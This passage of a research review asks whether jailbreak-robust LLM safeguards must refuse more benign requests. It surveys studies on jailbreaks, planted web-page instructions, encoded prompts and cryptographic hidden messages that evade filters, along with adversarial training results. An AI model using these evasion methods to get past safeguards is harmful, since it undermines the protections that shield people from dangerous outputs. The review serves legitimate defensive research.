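Someone who thinks the vision result still applies could also argue that safe completions hide the loss of helpfulness. GPT-5 withheld the numbers that o3 had supplied for the pyrotechnics question. It directed the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without values. A licensed technician who needed the numbers would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, but a count of bare refusals might miss the difference. The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal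 a 1 and a response that offers only safety education a 2, so some of the measured improvement may come from better refusals.

That objection is right about measurement, but a benign user usually loses less from a partial answer than from no answer, so this difference reduces the expected loss. Developers can also reduce the loss when a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

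### More information and more time to think

In the usual vision test, a classifier sees one picture and performs a fixed amount of computation. A safeguard for a language model can use more than the latest message:

- The draft answer is useful because an attacker can word the request in almost any way but still needs the harmful information to appear in the reply.
- The earlier conversation can reveal that someone has split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, so the safeguard need not refuse those parts to everyone.
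- The account's history may distinguish a laboratory that has asked about proteins for a year from a new user whose last ten requests were blocked.

A model can also spend more computation on a difficult request. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this makes models more robust by letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarially training them for the tasks or telling them about the attacks. In one set of tasks, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

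Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also tends to improve performance when there is no attack. Zaremba and colleagues found that a version of o1 that could process images generally became more accurate on both clean and adversarial images as it reasoned for longer. The trade-off in vision may therefore be partly specific to classifiers that answer in a single step. But the adversarial images had been optimised against Google's Bard, and an attacker who targeted o1 directly might have done much better.

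Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, they needed 15.6 to 16.8, with no steady improvement. When the testers transferred attacks that had worked at one level to another, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning therefore made attacks harder, but persistent testers still succeeded.

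Longer reasoning helped least with ambiguous requests. When the automated attacker could rewrite harmful prompts without restriction, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies on dual-use information rather than to a failure of robustness. Either way, thinking about a question for longer does not reveal who sent it. The tasks included no harmless requests that look dangerous, so the results do not show how longer reasoning affects over-refusal.

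Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, come closer to measuring both. They trained models to write down the intent of a request before responding. Their training examples describe the intent without declaring the request safe or harmful, because a wrong verdict could cause a needless refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewords the request fell from 88% to 19%. Models trained this way also refused fewer harmless requests with alarming keywords than models using the other defenses in the comparison. However, one adaptive attack still succeeded 49% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B, down from 99%.

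The strongest counterargument is that every additional source of information gives attackers another target. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that makes a model reason less, which was effective against o1-mini and less so against o1-preview. They also found that, at all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might learn to cause such loops deliberately.

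Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when attackers could access the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A developer can hide the reasoning, but the result shows that the benefit depends on what the attacker can reach. Attackers can also reach the draft answer, since many jailbreaks ask for a reply in code so that a filter will not recognise it.

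Extra computation at inference may not replace adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and recommends training on attacked data to increase the benefit. If that training makes a model refuse more benign requests, part of the trade-off returns.

These resources should reduce the over-refusal that comes with robustness when a rule is clear but hard to apply under pressure. The evidence for this is much weaker when a careful human reader would also find the request ambiguous.

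### The attacker needs a useful answer

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but someone who jailbreaks a language model needs an answer that is correct and detailed enough to use. If disguising the request makes the model's answer worse, the attacker may get past the safeguard and still gain little.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Judging whether a harmful answer would work takes expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers against the known solutions. They define the loss as

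$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without safeguards} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without safeguards}}.$$

The jailbroken accuracy is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model is normally right 90% of the time and a jailbreak lowers this to 60%, the tax is one third.

Eight kinds of attack reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 8% under the most damaging attack. How often an attack got past the safeguard did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

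*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a newer study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found by contrast that jailbreaks reduced performance less in stronger models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Many of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it.

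The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged across models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark requiring the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one requiring the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. All the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and all the models came from one company.

This loss matters for over-refusal because a developer doesn't need to block a disguise that ruins the answer. Benign users who write in the same way would then get answers instead of refusals. Leaving coded requests unblocked would probably prevent few refusals, since benign users rarely send questions in code. The loss would prevent more refusals if it were large for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Nikolić and colleagues found large losses for some attacks of this kind on Llama models. In tests by Zhu and colleagues,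 however, jailbreaks that relied on role play or planted instructions typically reduced the accuracy of every model above Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%.

Zhu and colleagues found no sign that attackers face a trade-off between evading a safeguard and getting an accurate answer, at least with the strongest attack they tested. Its disguises got past Anthropic's filters in 92% to 100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts, and lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. Versions that evaded the filters more successfully did not reduce accuracy more. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe, so a safeguard has to stop the strongest attacks itself.

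## Do proofs about language model defenses show an unavoidable cost?

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 prove limits on language model defenses, but none proves that robust safeguards in general must refuse benign requests. The closest is a cryptographic argument about filters, which implies false refusals on a huge scale, but only for a model built to obey hidden messages and a filter with too little computing power to read them. The other three papers study changes inside the model and programs that rewrite prompts. Their proofs either allow the trade-off to be negligible or concern something other than refusals.

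### Imperfect safety and forced refusals

A defense that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so any proof that perfect safety is impossible must also require the defense to be useful in some way, for example by leaving safe prompts unchanged. The proof then shows that a perfectly safe defense breaks this requirement, but not by how much. The defense might have to refuse a tenth of all safe prompts, or it might only have to change a few words in one of them.

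A lower bound on false refusals is a stronger result, of the form

$$\text{share of attacks that succeed} \leq m \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{false refusal rate} \geq g(m),$$

where $g(m)$ is a positive number. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues sets a limit of this kind on accuracy in their constructed image problem. The overlap between benign and disguised harmful requests would set one for safeguards, if anyone could measure it. A proof about perfect safety alone does not give $g(m)$ for any $m$ above zero, so it has no bearing on a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks.

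### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt and colleagues consider a program $D$ that rewrites each prompt $x$ before the model reads it. A score $f(x)$ measures how harmful the model's response to $x$ would be, and a response is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. They prove that $D$ cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
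- **Completeness:** $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt, so every response is safe.

The theorem assumes that the score is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. The proof is short:

1. Because the space is in one piece, the safe region has an edge. Some prompt $z$ on this edge is not safe, although there are safe prompts as close to it as one likes. Since the score is continuous, $f(z) = \tau$.
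2. The program leaves all the nearby safe prompts unchanged.
3. Since the program is continuous, it must leave $z$ unchanged too.
4. The response to $z$ therefore still has a score of $\tau$, which is not below the threshold.

The forced failure can be tiny. Suppose that prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and prompts below the threshold of 0.5 are safe. A continuous program that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But it can reflect everything above 0.5 to the other side, sending 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.1. This program fails only on the prompt at 0.5.

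Even that failure disappears if the program may alter safe prompts slightly. A program that lowers every score above 0.49 to 0.49 makes every response safe and changes the score of any safe prompt by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues prove a relaxed version of their theorem for such programs. If the scores of safe prompts may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the relaxed version guarantees only that some prompt at the threshold keeps a score of at least $\tau - \varepsilon$, which can be safe. They acknowledge that the original theorem is harmless if responses at the threshold are benign, and advise developers to choose the threshold accordingly.

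### When a whole region stays unsafe

A more serious failure requires a further condition. Let $G$ be the slope at which the score rises from $z$ into the unsafe region. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the program stretches the distance between two prompts, and let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. A whole region of prompts stays unsafe if

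$$G > \ell\,(K+1).$$

The program leaves $z$ in place, so it can move a prompt at distance $\delta$ from $z$ by at most $(K+1)\delta$. This lowers the score by at most $\ell(K+1)\delta$. If the score rises by more than $\ell(K+1)$ per unit of distance from $z$, the rewritten prompts stay above the threshold.

The condition fails for the program that reflects points on the line, because $G$, $\ell$ and $K$ all equal 1, and 1 is not greater than 2. It also fails whenever $\ell$ is as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the space, which tends to happen when the program moves prompts straight towards safety. The condition is easier to meet if the program moves prompts in directions that hardly affect the score.

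Bhatt and colleagues illustrated this in a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They scored prompts on a grid whose axes were how indirectly a prompt asks for harmful content and how much it invokes authority. Of the 82 grid cells with data, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated what different programs would do on this grid. The steepness condition held for a program that moved prompts almost exactly sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others.

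The condition failed for programs that moved prompts towards safer cells. Such a program left 55 cells unsafe with a reach of one grid step, and none with a reach of eight. These programs jump between cells, so the continuous theorem does not cover them. On this map, the theorem correctly predicted lasting failures for a program that did little to make prompts safer, but a more direct approach removed every failure.

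### Defenses outside the trilemma

Bhatt and colleagues list several defenses that their theorem does not cover, including hard blocklists, classifiers, output filters, systems that reject prompts, human review and safety training. The theorem applies only to continuous defenses, which excludes most filters, because a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a very similar one is discontinuous. In their counterexample, where prompts are points on a line, a program leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and sends all the others to 0, which preserves every safe prompt and makes every response safe. The theorem therefore does not rule out a filter with no false refusals and no missed attacks. Whether anyone can build one depends on how well it can recognise harmful prompts, which the topological argument does not address.

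Real prompts also do not form a connected space, because they are strings of separate symbols. Every program is continuous on a set of separate points, and there is no boundary for the proof to use. Bhatt and colleagues respond that any finite set of scored prompts can be part of a connected space with a continuous score, where the theorem holds. This is correct, but the point where the defense fails may then lie between real prompts and correspond to no text that anyone could send.

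They also prove a discrete version that needs no topology. If a program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every response safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same text. The program rewrites an unsafe prompt $u$ as a safe prompt $v$, and it leaves $v$ unchanged, so both come out as $v$. For example, it might replace "How do I kill a person without getting caught?" with "Why is murder illegal?", a question some students also ask.

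In the discrete version, it is impossible to tell after the rewrite which of the two questions the user typed, so a developer who wants to detect attacks has to do it beforehand. But the student still gets an answer. The result describes how a perfect rewriting defense would work and does not rule one out. Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless predict that the loss of ability caused by safety measures grows with the volume of unsafe prompts. The proof does not support this prediction for benign users, because it allows every safe prompt to pass through unchanged.

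They report that proof-checking software has verified the full theory, so any doubts concern the assumptions and not the mathematics.

### Hidden messages that filters cannot read

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study prompt-rejecting filters, which the trilemma leaves out. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

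The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to find

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ has to start from $r$ and square $t$ times in a row. Cryptographers believe that there is no faster way and that extra processors do not help. The person who made $n$ by multiplying two prime numbers has a shortcut.

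In a small example, $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. A solver who starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. The exponent $2^{10}$ is 1,024, which leaves 4 after division by 60, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use far larger numbers.

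In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to a puzzle unlocks it. Random choices normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out, but the filter cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

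This has a direct consequence for refusals. If a filter rejected many more of the hidden attacks than of the innocent prompts, its rejections would tell the two apart, and the theorem rules that out. Therefore

$$\text{false refusal rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of hidden attacks stopped} \;-\; \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small advantage that a fast filter can have. To stop 99% of these attacks, the filter would have to refuse almost 99% of the innocent prompts. Unlike the trilemma, this is a true lower bound on false refusals, and a severe one.

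However, the proof applies only to a very unusual model that checks every prompt for a hidden message and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that ordinary language models behave this way.

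A milder version of the same imbalance does exist, because a small filter may miss what a large model understands. Similarly, weaker models often failed to decode the encoded jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. But a developer can block encoded text with little effect on benign users. Blocking the attacks that Ball and colleagues constructed would affect those users much more, because the attacks look like ordinary prompts.

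Even for the constructed model, the trade-off is not inherent, because a filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzles too. Innocent prompts almost never contain a valid hidden request, so this filter could stop the attacks while refusing almost no benign users. This is similar to Prach and Lampert's image problems, where a robust classifier exists but the learner cannot obtain it.

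Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful would make little sense, because a developer could use it in place of the original model and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Alternatively, the model can refuse the request once it has decoded it, which fits their conclusion that intelligence and judgment belong together. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on small external filters, and it does not show that a robust model must refuse benign requests.

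Two extensions cover stronger defenses:

- **More powerful filters.** If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect the hidden requests. This requires a model that actively works with attackers.
- **Filters that rewrite prompts.** These fail if the hidden message survives the permitted edits, as a good watermark would. The proof does not require the rewriting to be continuous, so it applies to some programs that escape the trilemma.

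Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the proof uses a constructed definition of harm, in which an output is harmful if an imaginary judge with enough time to solve a puzzle inside the output would find a harmful message there. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result is more relevant to a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers than to readable instructions for making a weapon.

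### Removing every route from refusal to compliance

Safety training changes the model itself, so limits on external defenses do not apply to it. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that safety training faces its own trade-off. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space and consider small movements away from a harmful prompt. Some of these movements shift the model from refusing towards answering without changing the request's harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues call these refusal-escape directions.

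Ideally, a model's decision to refuse would depend only on what the request means. Chen and colleagues argue that removing every other influence on that decision competes with answering benign requests, because both rely on the same parts of the network. These are the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

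The proof relies on a property of analytic functions, which include polynomials and many other smooth functions. If two analytic functions agree on a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected space around it. For example, an analytic function that equals $x^2$ for all $x$ between 0 and 1 must equal 25 at $x = 5$. If it is also required to equal 7 there, no analytic function can meet both requirements. In the theorem, harmful prompts correspond to the interval from 0 to 1, and benign prompts correspond to 5. To remove every refusal-escape direction near harmful prompts, the layers must behave in a certain way there, and that determines how they behave near benign prompts.

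The trade-off is conditional on several assumptions:

- Around each harmful prompt, only certain directions affect the model's interpretation of the request as harmful, at least for very small movements.
- The relevant quantities are analytic on one connected region that contains both the harmful and the benign prompts. In networks that switch units on and off or route text to different modules, this holds only while the pattern of switching stays the same. Harmful and benign prompts that trigger different patterns may fall outside the theorem.
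- The attention and feed-forward layers have to do all the work of removing the directions, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
- The layers must meet both requirements exactly.
- The two requirements differ.

The theorem depends mainly on whether the requirements differ, because the rest of the proof follows almost immediately. Chen and colleagues think the requirements very likely do differ, but acknowledge that they have not proved this for every actual model.

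The demand for exactness matters just as much. The function

$$x^2 - 18\left(\frac{x}{5}\right)^{10}$$

is analytic and equals 7 at $x = 5$, yet between 0 and 1 it differs from $x^2$ by less than 0.000002. A model might similarly remove almost all of each refusal-escape direction and change its benign answers too little for anyone to notice. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and leave the size of any remaining trade-off to future work.

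Their experiments do not measure the trade-off either. They analysed 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of five models and five known attacks, and found that refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the shift from refusing to answering. This is evidence that the directions are relevant to jailbreaks, at least under the experiments' definitions. But the main experiments did not remove the directions from any model or count refusals of benign requests.

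### Steering a model towards safety

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, do measure a loss of helpfulness. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs, to push it towards a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Let $r$ be the strength of the push and $B$ the probability of a safe answer minus the probability of an unsafe one. They prove that

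$$B(r) \;\geq\; \tanh\big(k\,r + \operatorname{artanh} B(0)\big),$$

where $k$ depends on the model and on how cleanly the vector separates safe answers from unsafe ones. If a model starts with a 25% chance of a safe answer and $kr = 1$, the chance rises to at least 71%. Strong enough steering guarantees a safe answer to any prompt, but only if the vector still separates the two kinds of answer when an attacker has written the prompt.

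Helpfulness here means the probability $P$ of answering a question correctly. For questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector changes the scores of possible answers at random. They then prove that, with high probability,

$$P(r) \;\leq\; \frac{P(0)}{P(0) + \big(1-P(0)\big)\,a\,(1 + c\,r^2)},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive and $a$ is at most 1. For weak steering, safety therefore improves roughly in proportion to $r$, while the bound on helpfulness falls only in proportion to $r^2$.

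The square appears because small random changes partly cancel. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and two wrong answers 10% each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.1 and lowers the other by the same amount, on the model's logarithmic scale. The probability of the correct answer falls by only 0.08 percentage points. If the changes are ten times as large, it falls by 7.8 points, almost a hundred times as much.

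Experiments on Llama 2 13B followed this pattern. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn $B$ from negative to positive, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as law and medical genetics fell only moderately. These experiments are important evidence because the bound alone does not prove that weak steering does any harm. When $a$ is below 1, the bound starts above the model's actual accuracy.

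This loss is a poor guide to over-refusal because a wrong answer to a law question is not a refusal, and Wolf and colleagues did not measure refusals of benign requests separately. The theorem also covers only questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. Benign questions that resemble harmful ones, such as some chemistry questions, are most at risk of refusal, and steering might push the model directly towards refusing them. The loss could then grow in proportion to $r$ rather than $r^2$.

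Third, the loss comes from disturbing the network, not from safety itself. The formula contains $r^2$, so pushing a model away from safety lowers the bound as much as pushing it towards safety. When Wolf and colleagues steered a safety-trained version of Llama 2 towards racist answers, its accuracy also fell. They note that fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's parameters through further training, does not necessarily add random noise to unrelated answers. A different method of making the model safe could therefore avoid this loss.

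### What each proof implies for benign refusals

| Result | Defenses covered | What the proof rules out or limits | Does a cost in benign refusals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, continuous version | Continuous programs that rewrite prompts in a connected space | Leaving every safe prompt unchanged while making every response safe | No. In simple cases, a tiny change to borderline prompts is enough. |
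| Bhatt and colleagues, discrete version | Programs that rewrite a finite set of prompts | Doing both of these things without turning two different prompts into the same text | No. Every safe prompt can pass unchanged. |
| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Filters much faster than the model, without access to its internals | Detecting hidden harmful requests to a specially constructed model | Yes, for that model. More computing power or refusals by the model itself could avoid it. |
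| Ball and colleagues, output filters | Efficient filters, including some slower than the model | Detecting harmful outputs under a specially constructed definition of harm | Only in that constructed case, where a filter would block safe outputs almost as often as harmful ones. |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety built into the attention and feed-forward layers | Removing every refusal-escape direction exactly while keeping benign behaviour exactly as required, if the two requirements differ | Not shown. The change in benign behaviour could be negligible. |
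| Wolf and colleagues | Steering with added vectors | High accuracy on unrelated questions under strong steering | Not shown. The result concerns correct answers, and other methods may avoid the loss. |

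## Do robust safeguards refuse more benign requests in practice?

Most robust safeguards refuse more benign requests, but how many more depends heavily on the safeguard's design and the requests used to test it. After one kind of adversarial training, six open models refused an average of 47% of safe but alarming-looking prompts, up from about 2%. Anthropic's filters added less than half a percentage point to refusals of ordinary traffic. More robust models do not always refuse more, and much of the over-refusal looks avoidable, but nobody has yet shown that a safeguard with few false refusals can withstand the best adaptive attacks.

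### What a test has to measure

A result bears on the prediction only if researchers measured the same safeguard under adaptive attack and on benign requests. Both measurements are needed because a safeguard that refuses few benign requests may be easy to bypass, while a model can resist attacks by refusing everything. Researchers also need the refusal rate of the model without the safeguard, because ordinary models already refuse some benign requests.

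Few studies meet this standard. Some test the protected model with a fixed list of prompts. Others use standard attack programs, which are a harder test because they can search for prompts that work on that particular model. But these programs don't take into account how the defense works, unlike adaptive attacks or skilled people who probe a system long enough to learn its weaknesses.

Benign test sets differ just as much. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look risky, like the question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench is a larger set of harmless requests that look harmful. Companies can also count refusals in real traffic, where few requests look risky. If 1% of a company's traffic resembled XSTest's safe prompts, and a filter refused 40% of those requests and nothing else, its false refusal rate would be 40% on XSTest but only 0.4% on real traffic.

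XSTest is a poor measure of how much over-refusal is unavoidable. A safeguard has to refuse a benign request only if an attacker could send the same text to get harmful help, and explaining how to kill a Python process doesn't help an attacker hurt anyone. A robust model that refuses this question is making a mistake that a better model could avoid. High refusal rates on XSTest are therefore more evidence about current methods than about what robustness requires.

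### The first robust language models

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) credits an earlier method, R2D2, as the first adversarial training to make a language model more robust to several kinds of attack. R2D2 is very slow because it searches for hostile text during training. The paper's method, CAT, instead slightly changes the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and needs less than 1% as much computation.

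Both methods minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{toward}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{away}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{utility}}$$

- $L_{\text{toward}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an altered harmful request with a refusal.
- $L_{\text{away}}$ falls as the model becomes less likely to give the harmful answer.
- $L_{\text{utility}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce good answers from ordinary conversations.

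The utility term is meant to prevent over-refusal. R2D2's designers found that a model trained without it could end up refusing every prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues had a similar problem when the "away" term dominated training, so they limited how much a model could gain by reducing that term further. They also used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

The weights serve a similar purpose to the weight in TRADES. But TRADES measures accuracy on the same pictures that it then alters, while the utility term uses ordinary conversations, which probably include few harmless questions with alarming words. A model could therefore do well on all three terms and still refuse the Python question.

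Xhonneux and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", written in the same style as the harmful ones. They also ran three standard attacks on 40 harmful requests. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack on each model.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 0% | 87.5% |
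| Zephyr with R2D2 | 57.5% | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 1% | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini, untreated | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 35% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 10% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 40% for the best attack on R2D2, but its table of results gives 60%.)

R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, which added no safety, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands.

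CAPO is a variant of CAT that uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the model's answers with those of the original model, which discourages the new model from refusing everything. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO stopped every attack in the test and refused fewer harmless requests than CAT, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. However, 40 requests are a small sample, and none of the attacks targeted CAPO specifically.

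Exam scores can fail to reflect over-refusal. Researchers usually run MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, without the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. R2D2 scored 61.7% this way, slightly more than untreated Zephyr. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the chat formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of the 5,700 questions, CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, and untreated Zephyr refused none.

### MIXAT and the refusal of safe prompts

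*MIXAT* tested the CAT-trained Zephyr model from the table above on XSTest, where it refused 49.2% of the safe prompts. CAT seems to have almost no effect on helpfulness in the table because the 40 harmless requests were too easy to reveal over-refusal.

MIXAT keeps CAT's loss and most of its settings, so the utility term again has twice the weight of each safety term. In half of the training batches, it applies CAT's perturbations to reworded harmful requests instead of the originals. The correct reply to a harmful request is always "Sorry, I can't do that", so the training data contains no examples of the partial answers that OpenAI's safe completions rely on.

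The paper tested each model with 40 harmful requests, first unaltered and then under six kinds of attack. An attacker needs only one method to work, so the main measure is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Each cell below gives that share, then the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Model | Untreated | CAT | MIXAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100%, 1.2% | 70.0%, 49.2% | 15.0%, 26.0% |
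| Mistral-7B | 100%, 0.8% | 95.0%, 31.2% | 52.5%, 44.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0%, 2.0% | 82.5%, 51.6% | 25.0%, 60.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100%, 5.6% | 82.5%, 26.8% | 12.5%, 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100%, 0.8% | 92.5%, 47.6% | 15.0%, 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100%, 1.2% | 82.5%, 58.0% | 7.5%, 52.8% |
| Average | 98.3%, 1.9% | 84.2%, 44.1% | 21.3%, 47.3% |

MIXAT's results fit the prediction well when the trained models are compared with the untreated ones. Training made every model much harder to attack, but every model also refused far more safe prompts. Exam scores hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the increase in refusals. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 81.1% on MMLU before training and 80.7% after.

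CAT and MIXAT each let through at most one of the 40 undisguised requests, but MIXAT was much better at stopping disguised ones. Its refusal rate on safe prompts was only about three percentage points higher than CAT's on average, and it was lower on two of the six models. Most of the over-refusal was already present in the CAT models, which attackers could still defeat most of the time. This suggests that resisting disguises was not the main cause of over-refusal.

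This result shows that a large rise in refusals can bring little overall robustness, and that a developer can then gain a lot of robustness with few additional refusals. Some of the over-refusal may still come from learning to resist attacks, not just from learning to stop undisguised requests, because CAT is a form of adversarial training and protected models well against some individual attacks.

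Chance also has a large effect on how often a model refuses safe prompts. In the paper, three training runs of Zephyr used the same settings but different random starting points. In each run, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests, but the models refused 11.6%, 26.0% and 37.2% of safe prompts. Robustness can't explain those differences, so at least some of the refusals in the two worse runs weren't needed to reach it.

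The paper also varied the share of training batches that used reworded requests. When every batch did, Zephyr refused 6.4% of safe prompts, and attacks succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests. This is the best combination in the paper, but it comes from a single run. In the three most robust runs, attacks succeeded on 5% to 10% of harmful requests, and the models refused between 46% and 59% of safe prompts. This would fit a trade-off that becomes severe only at high robustness, but with 40 harmful requests, the difference between 5% and 12.5% is only three requests.

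Developers can also adjust the balance after training. MIXAT stores what the model has learned in a small add-on, and a developer can scale the add-on's effect from 0, which restores the original model, up to 1.5. Attacks on Zephyr succeeded less often as the scale increased. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 the model became much less useful because it over-refused. The paper treats this as confirmation of an "inherent trade-off", but as with TRADES, an adjustable balance doesn't rule out a better method that improves both robustness and usefulness.

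Several of the attacks searched for new prompts against each protected model, which made this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But none of them was designed to defeat MIXAT, and adversarial training remains vulnerable to adaptive attackers, according to the paper itself. The true attack success rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

### Reducing refusals after training

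If over-refusal is partly a mistake, developers should be able to correct some of it without making the model much easier to attack. Yi, Li and colleagues tried this with a method called LATPC in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025).

LATPC begins with adversarial training. A model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and some of that difference triggers the model's refusals. During training, LATPC removes part of what triggers refusal and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

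Before this training, the model's internal activity on harmless requests that look harmful was similar to its activity on ordinary harmless requests. Afterwards, that activity had shifted partway towards the model's activity on harmful requests. Yi and colleagues think this shift explains the rise in refusals.

The second stage, calibration, happens while the model is in use. A simple classifier checks whether the model's internal activity looks like that of a harmless request with alarming wording. If so, the program shifts the activity towards that of ordinary harmless requests, but only as far as needed.

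The researchers measured over-refusal on 130 prompts from OR-Bench and ran a published attack with and without calibration. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the share of benign prompts refused.

| Model | Untreated | Adversarial training only | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.8%, 10.0% | 67.9%, 52.3% | 13.8%, 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3%, 22.5% | 10.7%, 83.1% | 26.4%, 45.0% |
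| Gemma-7B | 24.5%, 13.1% | 0%, 48.5% | 0%, 33.1% |

(The paper's main results give a refusal rate of 26.2% for Llama3-8B with calibration, ten points lower than the figure here.)

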